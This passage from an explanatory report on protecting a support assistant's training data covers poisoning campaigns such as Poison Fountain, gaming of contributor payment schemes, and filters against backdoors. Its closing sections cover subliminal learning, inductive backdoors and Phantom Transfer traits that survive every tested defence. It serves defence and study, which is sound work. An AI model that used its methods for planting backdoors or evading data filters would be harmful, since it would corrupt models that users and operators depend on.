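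Their defence against swapped images is to publish a hash with every link and discard any image that doesn't match. This catches every swapped image, but it also discards images that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million of those still matched, so a strict check would discard 62% of the available images. A more tolerant hash would accept resized images, but attackers can craft images that get past it. For snapshots, the researchers suggest waiting a day before release and including any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes.

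Six of the datasets have since added hashes, which the most popular download tool can check, but three newer datasets the researchers examined had none. Wikipedia has also become a small part of language models' training data. It accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

Comments on ordinary web pages now look like a broader route into training data. The paper's estimate that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion is the product of three figures: 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The first figure wouldn't apply to an attacker who targeted only pages with comments, so the chance would rise to about 4%. Placing 250 documents would then take roughly 6,300 successfully posted comments.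 The filters barely distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones, which survived filtering at a similar rate of 7.2%.

Comments also complicate the provenance record, which names the website even though a stranger may have written half the page. The paper suggests separating comments from the main text, treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what visitors have added. Removing all comments would be simpler but would lose a lot of genuine conversation, including customers' descriptions of problems that no official page mentions.

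### Poison Fountain and r/poison

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023. By 2026, people were openly organising such attacks. Poison Fountain, a service that appeared around the start of that year, generates faulty code and text for website owners to serve to AI companies' crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the service's stated aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

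Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of the service's responses and checked 322 by hand. They found defects in 68% of those, including invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the published filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, nearly the same rate as ordinary code from GitHub (95.0%). The filters mostly check a file's format and don't test whether the program works. StarCoder2 was trained on code repositories, not web pages, so someone would also have to upload the faulty code to a repository before it could reach such a model.

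Some output from tools of this kind is already in public collections. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses in Common Crawl, an archive that many training sets draw on. These included output from Poison Fountain and from *tarpits*, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. One tarpit page was also in FineWeb, a finished pretraining dataset.

The figure of 564 isn't really comparable to the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiment, even though it is larger. Those 250 documents all paired the same trigger with the same response, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary and a great deal of correct code contradicts them. Zhang and colleagues followed the material into training collections but did not measure its effect on a trained model, and nobody else appears to have shown that Poison Fountain has damaged one. In the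 project's Reddit forum, 40% of threads contain a claim that it works and 16% contain doubts, but the developer wrote more than half of the posts.

Operators still have reason to keep this material out. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, so a filter that recognises one version may miss the next. Asking a language model to find the defects is unreliable, because the six that Zhang and colleagues tried agreed with human reviewers only weakly to moderately (kappas of 0.16 to 0.57). Running code against tests is a better check. An operator whose crawler respects website owners' refusals will probably also collect less junk. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a feature from Cloudflare, an internet services company, that leads unauthorised crawlers through realistic but irrelevant pages.

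The other well-known effort is a Reddit group that AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison, though Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. It had 46,000 followers by August 2026. Members invent news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, and in June one did. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that the search engine's AI summary stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger blames both the group and the AI's poor handling of its sources.

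The story demonstrably affected a search-based answer, in which a model summarises pages the system has just looked up, but this isn't evidence that it changed any model's parameters. A search-based answer is also much easier to repair, because the operator can immediately stop using the offending page, whereas a poisoned model may need more training. By August the DuckDuckGo answer seemed to be correct again, according to AdNews.

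Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts "clearly satire". Most human readers would agree, since one post gave Vance's age at death as 205. An AI summary can omit such clues and keep the false claim, so the operator can't rely on Reddit to remove these posts. If the support assistant looks up delivery delays online, for instance, it should use the courier's own status page, not a forum.

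### Data from the operator's own engineers

The operator should also check data that its own engineers contribute. Suppose they have a language model write 50,000 refund conversations to fill the gap that the vendor left. If the model wrongly states that customers have 30 days to return goods, it may repeat that mistake in thousands of conversations. Human writers would make mistakes too, but probably not all the same one. The provenance record for *synthetic data* should therefore list the model that wrote each item, its version, the instructions it received and any documents it drew on.

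Engineers also use models to rewrite web text more cleanly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that rewriting removed attacks based on gibberish or repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. A rewritten claim may be more fluent than the original, and it seems to come from the operator's own model if it has no link back to the web page. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that model-written data can also carry hidden traits that survive checks on the dataset.

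A more ordinary mistake is to let test questions leak into the training data. The questions may be on a public web page that a crawler collects, or an engineer may use the product's failures on the test as examples for the next round of training. If a share *c* of the questions leaks and the model memorises the answers, a product with true accuracy *a* will score

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

With *a* at 70% and *c* at 20%, the support assistant would score 76% without having improved. Searching the training data for long passages that also occur in the test catches direct copies but misses paraphrases. Another check is to write new questions after collecting the training data and compare scores on the old and new questions. But with 1,000 old questions and 300 new ones, a six-point gap would only just be statistically significant, so a small leak could easily go undetected.

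A malicious insider is harder to guard against than a stranger because the insider may run the checks. If an engineer alters a dataset before anyone hashes it, the altered data will pass later hash checks. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain datasets are honest, so their defence doesn't help here. In 2024 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. Landymore relays an anonymous source's claim that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies, though the article gives no indication that they have tampered with their employers' data.

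The usual precaution is to require a second person's approval for any change to the training data or code, and to keep the provenance record where the engineers who prepare the data can't edit it. The operator can also have a second engineer rebuild the dataset by checking the raw files against the hashes made on arrival, running the recorded code and comparing the result with the dataset about to enter training. If the processing gives the same result every time, any difference points to a change that nobody recorded. Rebuilding won't reveal poison that was already in the raw files, and it fails if the two engineers collude.

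## Scoring and paying contributors

The checks described so far decide whether to accept a contribution. An operator may also want to know how much each accepted contribution improves the product, so that it can renew the right contracts, pay more for useful data and give reliable sources more weight in training. But once money or influence depends on a score, contributors have a reason to raise the score itself, which can be easier than supplying better data. If the support assistant's operator paid its vendor for improvement on a fixed set of test questions, the vendor could earn more by writing items that resemble those questions, even if customers were asking about other things.

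### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let *v*(*S*) be the improvement in product quality, over some baseline, when the operator trains only on data from the contributors in the set *S*. If *N* is the set of all contributors, the *leave-one-out value* of contributor *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*),

which is what the product would lose if *i* alone had never contributed.

Suppose A and B hold identical conversations about orders, and C holds conversations about refunds that are useful only to an assistant that already understands orders. The assistant's score rises by 20 points with data from A, B or both, by 0 with data from C alone, and by 30 with data from C plus A, B or both. Leave-one-out gives A and B a value of 0 each, because removing one leaves the other's identical data, and gives C a value of 10. An operator that dropped both A and B as worthless would lose all 30 points.

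The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this mistake. It is the average improvement a contributor brings by joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
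| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 11.67 | 11.67 | 6.67 |

The three values add up to the full 30 points, so an operator can use them to divide a fixed budget. Calculating them requires a separate training run for every combination of contributors, or about a million runs for 20 contributors. In practice, operators sample some of the orders in which contributors could be added, or treat whole groups as single contributors.

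Shapley values also depend on choices that have no effect on the finished product. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that an operator must decide how to score a model trained on very little data. One popular software package ignores any set of fewer than five items by default. If the operator in the example decides that one contributor's data alone are never enough to build a product, and so counts their gain as zero, C's value doubles to 13.33, while A's and B's fall to 8.33 each. Both rules are defensible, so a dishonest operator could pick the one that favours the contributors it prefers. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) found that adding noise to the test data also changed the values, pushing them towards zero. Contributors therefore have good reason to want the scoring rule in the contract before anyone calculates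 a score.

### One contributor with several accounts

If A enters the same data under two accounts, there are three identical datasets. C arrives first in only a quarter of the orders, so C's value is 7.5. The three copies share the remaining 22.5 equally. A's total rises from 11.67 to 15 and B's falls to 7.5, although the product hasn't changed. With ten accounts, A would get 18.94.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by opening more accounts. The proof doesn't depend on copied data. If two contributors each hold half of something that is useless without the other half, each gets 1/2 of its value. If one of them splits its half between two accounts, all three pieces are indispensable, so each account gets 1/3 and that contributor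 collects 2/3.

One remedy is to group near-identical items and value each group once. In Burnat and Davidson's experiment with eight contributors, copying data across several accounts multiplied a contributor's Shapley payment by 1.74, and grouping reduced this to 0.96. But splitting a dataset into three parts without copying anything still multiplied the payment by about 1.6, because the parts had no items in common to group. Only knowing that the accounts had the same owner prevented this gain. A loose definition of "near-identical" made matters worse by merging the data of unrelated contributors.

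With grouping, the operator must also decide how to divide each group's payment. In the example, A and B's shared data would be worth 25 and C's 5. If the operator split the 25 equally among accounts, A would raise its total share from 12.5 to 16.67 by having a second account.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends measures that resist copying, including leave-one-out and the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a contributor's effect over all combinations of the others, weighting each combination equally.

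| Measure | A | B | C | A's total with two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley | 11.67 | 11.67 | 6.67 | 15 |
| Banzhaf | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to total 30 | 11.54 | 11.54 | 6.92 | 13.64 |

A gains nothing from a second account under the Banzhaf value, but the three values add up to 32.5 instead of 30. If the operator rescales them to fit its budget, the second account becomes profitable again. Leave-one-out resists copying only because it pays nothing for data that someone else also has. Its results also varied greatly from run to run in Burnat and Davidson's experiment.

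Even if contributors can't exploit the payment rule by copying, copied items still get extra weight when the operator trains the model on the raw submissions. The operator therefore also has to remove duplicates from the training set.

### Raising a score while the product stays the same

A contributor can also manipulate its score from a single account. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) simulated federated learning with ten contributors. One contributor mixed a few synthetic images into its training data, mostly of kinds its data lacked. In the most successful case, this raised the contributor's share of the total Shapley value from 5.5% to 16.8% and moved it from last place to second. The model's accuracy stayed at about 77%. Leave-one-out values could be manipulated in the same way.

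The effect was smaller elsewhere. The attacker typically finished between fourth and seventh, and contributors who already ranked high gained little. Accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose by 7 points in another. Still, in most cases an operator watching accuracy would have had little reason to suspect anything. A standard filter for unusual updates identified the attacker less often than random guessing would have.

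How far this counts as cheating is debatable, because synthetic examples of missing categories might help the model. The operator would complain that it paid for scarce real data and received data it could have generated itself. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) describes a more clear-cut manipulation of the scores that data markets use for pricing. The most effective version requires no knowledge of how the data are distributed.

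A contributor can also poison the data and still score well, because the scores come from ordinary test questions, which can miss a backdoor. The writer who poisons one item in eight would probably earn nearly as much as an honest colleague. Shapley values are more effective against work that is simply bad. In Burnat and Davidson's experiment, a contributor who submitted wrong labels was paid 57% of what an honest contributor received.

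### Paying for agreement

Preference ratings often have no true answer, and training a separate model to value each rater would be far too expensive. *Peer prediction* instead pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's. Paying for simple agreement would fail at once, because everybody could choose the first option every time. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, therefore subtract chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does:

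score = (rate of agreement on the same item) − (rate of agreement on different items).

In their example, two honest raters both choose the first answer on 40% of shared items and both choose the second on 30%, so they agree on 70%. Each chooses the first answer 55% of the time, so their answers to two unrelated items match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The score is the difference, 0.195. If both always choose the first answer, their answers always match on shared and unrelated items alike, so they score zero. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no other strategy pays better than honesty, provided each rater's answers can depend only on that rater's opinion.

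Collusion breaks that condition. Suppose two raters agree to choose the first answer whenever the question has an even number of words, which is true of half the questions. They always agree on the same item and agree half the time on different ones, so without reading any answers they score 0.5, more than twice the honest score. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is general. If raters can coordinate on a feature of the items that takes little effort to check, no rule that uses only their reports, without prior knowledge of how honest opinions are distributed, can guarantee that honesty pays best.

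One recommended approach is to have a trusted evaluator rate a random sample of the items. Raters earn a bonus for matching the evaluator on those items and a flat rate on all others. This is similar to using gold items. It takes fewer trusted ratings than combining the same checks with peer prediction. One explanation is that the combined scheme still pays colluders for agreeing with each other, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

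The bonus has to be large enough to make careful rating worthwhile. Suppose a careful rater matches the evaluator 90% of the time and a guesser 50%. If the operator checks a share *p* of items and pays a bonus *b* for each match on a checked item, a careful rater earns an average of 0.4*pb* more per item than a guesser. If the rater values the extra effort at 10 cents per item and the operator checks 5% of items, the bonus must exceed $5. If the operator checks 20%, it must exceed only $1.25.

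Experiments on whether people collude have given mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes one in which paid online workers quickly settled on untruthful answers that earned more, while workers on fixed pay were more honest. But the experiment made collusion easy, because workers played many rounds, saw exactly what each outcome paid, and needed no effort to find the truth. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which collusion wasn't a problem, perhaps because there were many possible answers to coordinate on.

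Raters who copy the same chatbot give matching answers, as if they had colluded. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the operator label the items with a chatbot too, then calculate the peer-prediction score separately for the items that received each chatbot label. Within each group, two raters who only copy the chatbot don't agree much more on the same item than on different ones, so their scores are low. On preference ratings, a randomly chosen honest rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary method. The cheaters were simulated and used the same chatbot as the operator, and the method works less well if the two use different models. Even 85% seems too low to justify cutting anyone's pay without a further check.

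### Making honesty the best strategy

Most users don't want payment, but a user who rates answers may want the assistant to behave in a particular way, and may exaggerate their ratings to get it. A system is *strategyproof* if nobody can bring the result closer to what they want by misreporting their preferences.

Suppose five users report how long the assistant's answers should be, and their true preferences are 50, 80, 100, 120 and 150 words. If everyone reports honestly and the operator takes the average, the result is 100 words. But the last user can report 400 and raise the average to 150, the length they want. If the operator takes the median instead, the result is 100 words whether that user reports 150 or 400, and reporting less than 100 would move it further from what they want.

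In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) tried to extend strategyproofness from single numbers to whole models. Strategyproofness removes the reason to lie even if every contributor has an agenda, whereas tolerance of Byzantine contributors usually assumes that most people are honest. They also consider strategyproofness fairer to minorities than discarding outliers.

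Neither property implies the other. Strategyproofness, as Farhadkhani and colleagues define it, covers a single user who wants the model to be as close as possible to their preferred one. It doesn't cover someone who wants to plant a backdoor or who controls many accounts. Three extra accounts that each report 400 words would raise the median in the example from 100 to 135.

Licchavi is a system that learns one model per user and one shared model. It limits each user's influence on any parameter of the shared model, much as a median does. Licchavi is provably strategyproof if two conditions hold: a user who honestly answers enough questions reveals the model they prefer, and the error on each user's data splits into separate parts, one per parameter. Without the second condition, there is provably no general limit on how much a user can gain by lying.

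The second condition fails for language models, whose parameters work together. The paper offers an approximate guarantee for very large numbers of users, but leaves part of the derivation to future work. In a trial on tweets from 100 users, Licchavi improved next-word prediction about as much as a standard method did, but the trial did not test whether anyone could gain by lying.

### Weighting by reputation

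Operators often know something about a contributor that the data don't show, such as a qualification or a good record. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, turn this knowledge into a weight for each training item:

*w* = *q* × *v* × *r* × *T*,

where *q* measures how closely the item's effect on the model resembles that of other items, *v* is how well someone has verified the data, *r* is the contributor's reputation and *T* falls as the item ages. (This *v* is unrelated to the *v*(*S*) above.) Using *q* alone amounts to Krum, an established defence against bad contributors.

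Multiplying the factors works badly if the credentials are unreliable. In tests on a small wine dataset, credentials helped only when their correlation with true quality was above about 0.5, and random credentials nearly doubled Krum's error. The paper therefore favors averaging *q* with the credentials. A more cautious adaptive version checks whether the credentials correlate with *q*, and if they don't, ignores them and uses Krum. The table gives error rates on the wine data when 30% of the items came from attackers.

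| What the attackers did | Equal weights | Krum | Averaged | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted wrong labels | 29.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Also faked credentials | 29.1% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 9.3% |
| Made the bad items resemble good ones | 26.1% | 9.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Did both | 26.1% | 9.0% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

Faked credentials made the averaged version worse than Krum, whereas the adaptive version detected the mismatch and did no worse. However, falling back on Krum would have done harm on a larger dataset of 20,000 items, where Krum's error was 34.1%, compared with 29.3% for equal weights. The adaptive version also gives everyone equal weight if all the credentials look good, so attackers who all obtained good credentials could disable the defence when the honest contributors were also well qualified.

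The gains also shrank as datasets grew. On the two largest, averaging reduced Krum's error by only 16% and 2%. All the credentials were simulated, so the results depend on assumptions about how well real ones predict quality.

When errors are subtle, it may be more useful to judge contributors than single items, because an operator can learn little from one doubtful label but can see a pattern in a hundred from the same person. In a test with ten contributors, four of them bad, weighting by contributor reduced the error by 88% when the wrong labels were hard to spot, while weighting by item reduced it by only 17%.

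Weighting by reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage. With the paper's typical values, an established contributor with verified data might have *v* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9. A new contributor with unverified data might have *v* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.4, so their items would count about one-seventh as much. Zahn and colleagues suggest a minimum reputation for the first ten contributions, but did not use it in their experiments.

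### Choosing a scheme

The safest way to pay a vendor is probably a fixed price per accepted item, plus a bonus based on random checks. The vendor can raise its bonus mainly by doing better work, and it gains nothing by colluding with other vendors. To help decide whether to renew the contract, the operator can compare trial models trained with and without the vendor's data, as long as the vendor never sees the test questions. If two vendors supply similar data, the operator should also test a model trained without either vendor's data, since each may look worthless when only one is left out.

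Paying ordinary users by score is a bad idea because a fake account costs only a few cents, and any higher payment per account would attract fakes. Giving each user a small, equal influence is better. Taking the median across accounts works well for preferences such as answer length, provided the accounts are hard to create in bulk.

Leave-one-out works best for a developer who supplies one large dataset, because the operator needs only one extra training run. Before the test, the operator should check for overlap with data it already has and agree a fee or a pricing rule. If the dataset is a small part of the total, the difference between the results with and without it may be too small to distinguish from chance, and paying a flat fee is then more honest than relying on a precise-looking score. Verified credentials and a good record can help the operator decide how closely to check a developer's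 data, but they are a poor reason to skip the checks, since it was a trusted maintainer who put the backdoor in XZ Utils.

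## Filtering out suspect data before training

Pay and weighting give contributors reasons to send good data, but some bad items will still arrive, and people can't check a million items by hand. Operators therefore use *filters*, automatic tests that pick out suspect items before training. Every filter assumes that bad data differ from good data in a particular way, and it fails when that assumption is wrong.

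| Filter | What it assumes about bad items |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication | They contain a known sign, or repeat one another |
| Outlier detection | They resemble one another and differ from a clean majority |
| AI judge | They look wrong to a careful reader |
| Effect on a trained model | They increase the model's error on ordinary cases |

### Rules and deduplication

A rule can reject answers that are too short, in the wrong language or full of broken characters, which removes a lot of careless work. To remove exact duplicates, the operator converts each item to a standard form, hashes it and keeps one copy per hash. To find near-duplicates, the operator can split each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and group the items that share most of their runs.

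Deduplication doesn't catch an item that a contributor sends in a thousand different wordings. It can also discard useful information, such as how many customers ask where their parcel is, which shows how often the product will get that question.

Other rules look for unusual words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues calculated for each word

ratio = (frequency in the suspect data) / (frequency in a trusted dataset),

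and removed every item containing a word whose ratio exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that the rule would remove at most 5% of an ordinary dataset. The rule caught every poisoned item in a standard backdoor dataset, where an invented trigger word gave them away. A trigger made of common words would be harder to find.

### Outlier detection

A trained model represents each item internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding or representation, and similar items usually get similar numbers. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses these numbers to look for poisoned images.

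1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, take the representation *h*ⱼ of every item with that label and subtract the average, *h̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* along which these differences vary most.
4. Score each item by its position along that direction, (*h*ⱼ − *h̄*) · *v*, and remove the most extreme items.
5. Train again on the rest.

The method works because a trigger strongly predicts the label, so the model learns to represent it prominently. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) adds that poisoned items become more similar to one another than to clean items with the same label.

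*Activation clustering* starts from a similar idea. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) points out that, within a class, a poisoned model recognises clean items by their real features and backdoored items by the trigger. The operator compresses the activity of the model's last hidden layer to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. A class with a small, separate cluster is suspect. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the algorithm produces two clusters even when the data is clean, and that a subtle trigger, such as a single changed pixel, may not separate the items well.

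Both methods work less well when poison is rare. If a share *ε* of a group is poisoned and lies at an average distance *δ* from the clean items, it adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*δ*² to the variance along that direction. With 500 poisoned items in a group of 10,000, this is 0.0475*δ*². With 250 in a million it is 0.00025*δ*², so the poison would have to lie about 14 times as far from the clean items to add the same variance. A small share may be enough for an attack. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), backdoors in code models worked every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

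The support assistant's answers don't have a small set of labels, so its operator would have to group them by subject first. This could help a good deal. If all 250 poisoned items were among 5,000 items about refunds, they would make up 5% of that group.

### An AI model as judge

A language model can read every item and decide whether it looks suspicious. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 items from a dataset, list any suspicious themes and check each item against the list. This method also caught every item with the invented trigger word, but it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

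A judge can do much better when it is given a description of the attack. The researchers reconstructed an attack that hides the answers to quiz questions in the choice of a flower's name. When they described the code to GPT-5, it removed all 1,035 poisoned items and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones. An operator will rarely have such a description in advance.

Poisoned data can also look harmless. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a one-word trigger to a small number of requests in a mostly harmless dataset and paired each with the answer "Sure". A judge checking for harmful answers would find none, but a simple rule that flags repeated answers might do better.

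### Rejecting items that make a model worse

An operator can also judge data by their effect on the model. In a leave-one-out comparison, it trains the model with and without each batch and rejects the batch if including it raises the error on trusted test data by more than chance would explain. Testing a million items individually would take a million training runs, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, mostly for small models that predict a number.

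*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes three defenses against poisoned data. TRIM repeatedly looks for the subset of the data that a model can fit with the least error, and trains on that subset. Proda fits models to many random samples, refits each model to the items it predicts best, and chooses the one with the lowest error. DUTI uses a small trusted dataset to find the training items with the most influence on the error.

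Most such defences depend on the operator knowing what share of the data is poisoned. If an operator using TRIM expects 10% and the true figure is zero, TRIM will discard the 10% of honest items that fit worst, which are likely to be the unusual ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed attacks that change more items by smaller amounts. These got past the existing defences, and in some cases the filtered model did worse than one with no defence. Their filter, BayesClean, rejects items by comparing them with the model's uncertainty about its predictions, so the operator doesn't need to know the poisoned share.

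A backdoor can escape this kind of filter entirely, because the trusted test data won't contain the trigger.

### Why most flagged items are clean

Even an accurate filter mostly removes clean data when poison is rare. If a share *π* of the items is poisoned, and the filter flags a share *r* of the poisoned items and a share *f* of the clean ones, the share of flagged items that are poisoned is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

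Suppose 250 of the support assistant's 1,000,000 items are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean items. It removes 225 poisoned items and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about 2% of the items it flags are poisoned. For half of the flagged items to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one in 4,400 clean items.

Poisoned items make up 2% of those the filter flags, nearly 90 times their share of the whole dataset, which makes the filter a good guide for human reviewers. If reviewers read 135 randomly chosen flagged items, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned. Without the filter, they would have to read about 12,000 items for the same chance.

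The 25 poisoned items that get through are probably too few to teach a model to produce gibberish, since even 100 documents failed to do that in the pretraining experiment. But 20 items were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages in one fine-tuning test. An attacker who knows the filter's catch rate can submit 2,500 items so that 250 get through, though the other 2,250 might draw attention.

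A second filter with the same accuracy gives the operator a choice, provided the two make independent mistakes.

| Rule | Poisoned items left | Clean items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what one filter flags | 25 | 10,000 |
| Remove what either filter flags | 2 or 3 | 19,900 |
| Remove only what both filters flag | 47 or 48 | 100 |

Two AI judges with similar training would probably miss many of the same items, so combining them would help less than the table suggests. A judge and a word-frequency rule are more likely to make different mistakes.

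### Losing rare dialects and topics

Losing 10,000 clean items out of a million at random would do little harm, but filters tend to make their mistakes on unusual data. Suppose 5,000 of the support assistant's items are in a regional dialect, and the filter wrongly flags 40% of these and 0.8% of everything else. It still wrongly flags only about 1% of items overall, but it removes 2,000 of the 5,000 dialect items. Losing one of the many questions about parcel tracking would barely affect the assistant, but it has few other examples of how these customers write.

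Filtering can also remove harmless data on particular topics. When Draganov and colleagues ran their word-frequency rule on model-written answers, it reacted to the formatting of computer code. It flagged a harmless sorting program, database query and loop that prints a greeting, among other answers. If an operator had deleted everything the rule flagged, its model could have been worse at programming.

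The operator can limit this damage by measuring false flags separately for each dialect and subject, and by having someone who knows the dialect read flagged items before they are deleted. It could also set a more lenient threshold for groups whose text the filter wrongly flags too often, but an attacker who learned of this could write poison in a dialect that gets the lenient threshold.

### Traits hidden in harmless text

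Two discoveries from 2025 are a more basic problem for filters, because the individual training items can be harmless.

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up another model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what remained. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. The number lists that planted the German backdoor worked through the same effect.

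*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. The vector gives the teacher a preference for cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's output acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference. Different models represent cats differently, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one to another.

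The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on to the model, and not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

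Subliminal learning also takes a lot of text. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, note that demonstrations typically use tens of thousands of examples. In their test, a few hundred were enough when the student was given the teacher's probability for every possible next word. Ordinary text shows only the word the teacher produced, so the student needs many more examples to average out the noise.

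Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced *inductive backdoors*, in which a model generalises from its training data to a trigger or behaviour that no training item states. In a hypothetical case, a writer could supply conversations in which the support assistant grants every refund in December 2024 and December 2025 but follows the policy in other months. The assistant might then grant every refund in December 2026, a date that appears nowhere in the data. *Lilith* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model trained with one trigger also responds to triggers it has never seen. Searching the data for the exact trigger would find nothing in either case.

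Filters can sometimes catch these attacks if the operator knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from the inductive-backdoor work. One used facts about Hitler to make a model adopt his persona, and the other used Israeli dishes. An AI judge given a description of each attack caught every poisoned item in both datasets. The word-frequency rule, given a clean version of each dataset for comparison, caught every poisoned item in the Hitler dataset but none in the Israeli dishes dataset.

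### A preference that filters couldn't remove

Draganov and colleagues designed *Phantom Transfer* to make subliminal learning work with ordinary instruction data and between different models. They told a teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to love one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave very short answers to requests from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions.

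The researchers removed every overt sign of the preference in two steps. They first discarded any answer that matched one of roughly 100 patterns per subject. The patterns were broad enough to include "lovely", "brilliant" and "postcode" on the British list, and "tax" and "freedom" on the Reagan list. An AI judge then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers dropped the answer if the judge detected even slight favourable sentiment in any rating. The surviving answers look ordinary. One from the pro-British set converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

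The team fine-tuned four models on these answers and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. On average, the models named the teacher's favourite 51% of the time, compared with 0.25% after training on answers from a teacher with no such instruction.

The researchers then tried 11 defences on Gemma-3's answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the filtered or rewritten data. "Informed" filters used information that no real operator would have, such as a full description of the attack or a clean version of the same dataset.

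| Defence | Average of the four targets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 46% | 76% |
| Remove a random 10% | 60% | 36% | 78% |
| Word frequency | 63% | 36% | 84% |
| Word frequency, informed | 61% | 34% | 84% |
| AI judge | 54% | 34% | 74% |
| AI judge, informed | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 33% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 50% | 30% | 64% |
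| Spectral signatures | 63% | 36% | 78% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 58% | 36% | 82% |
| Isolation forest, another outlier detector | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 32% | 0% | 56% |

Paraphrasing roughly halved the effect, and the classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but no defence stopped all four attacks. The word-frequency rules and AI judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean data. Each figure for a single target comes from one training run, so small differences between defences mean little.

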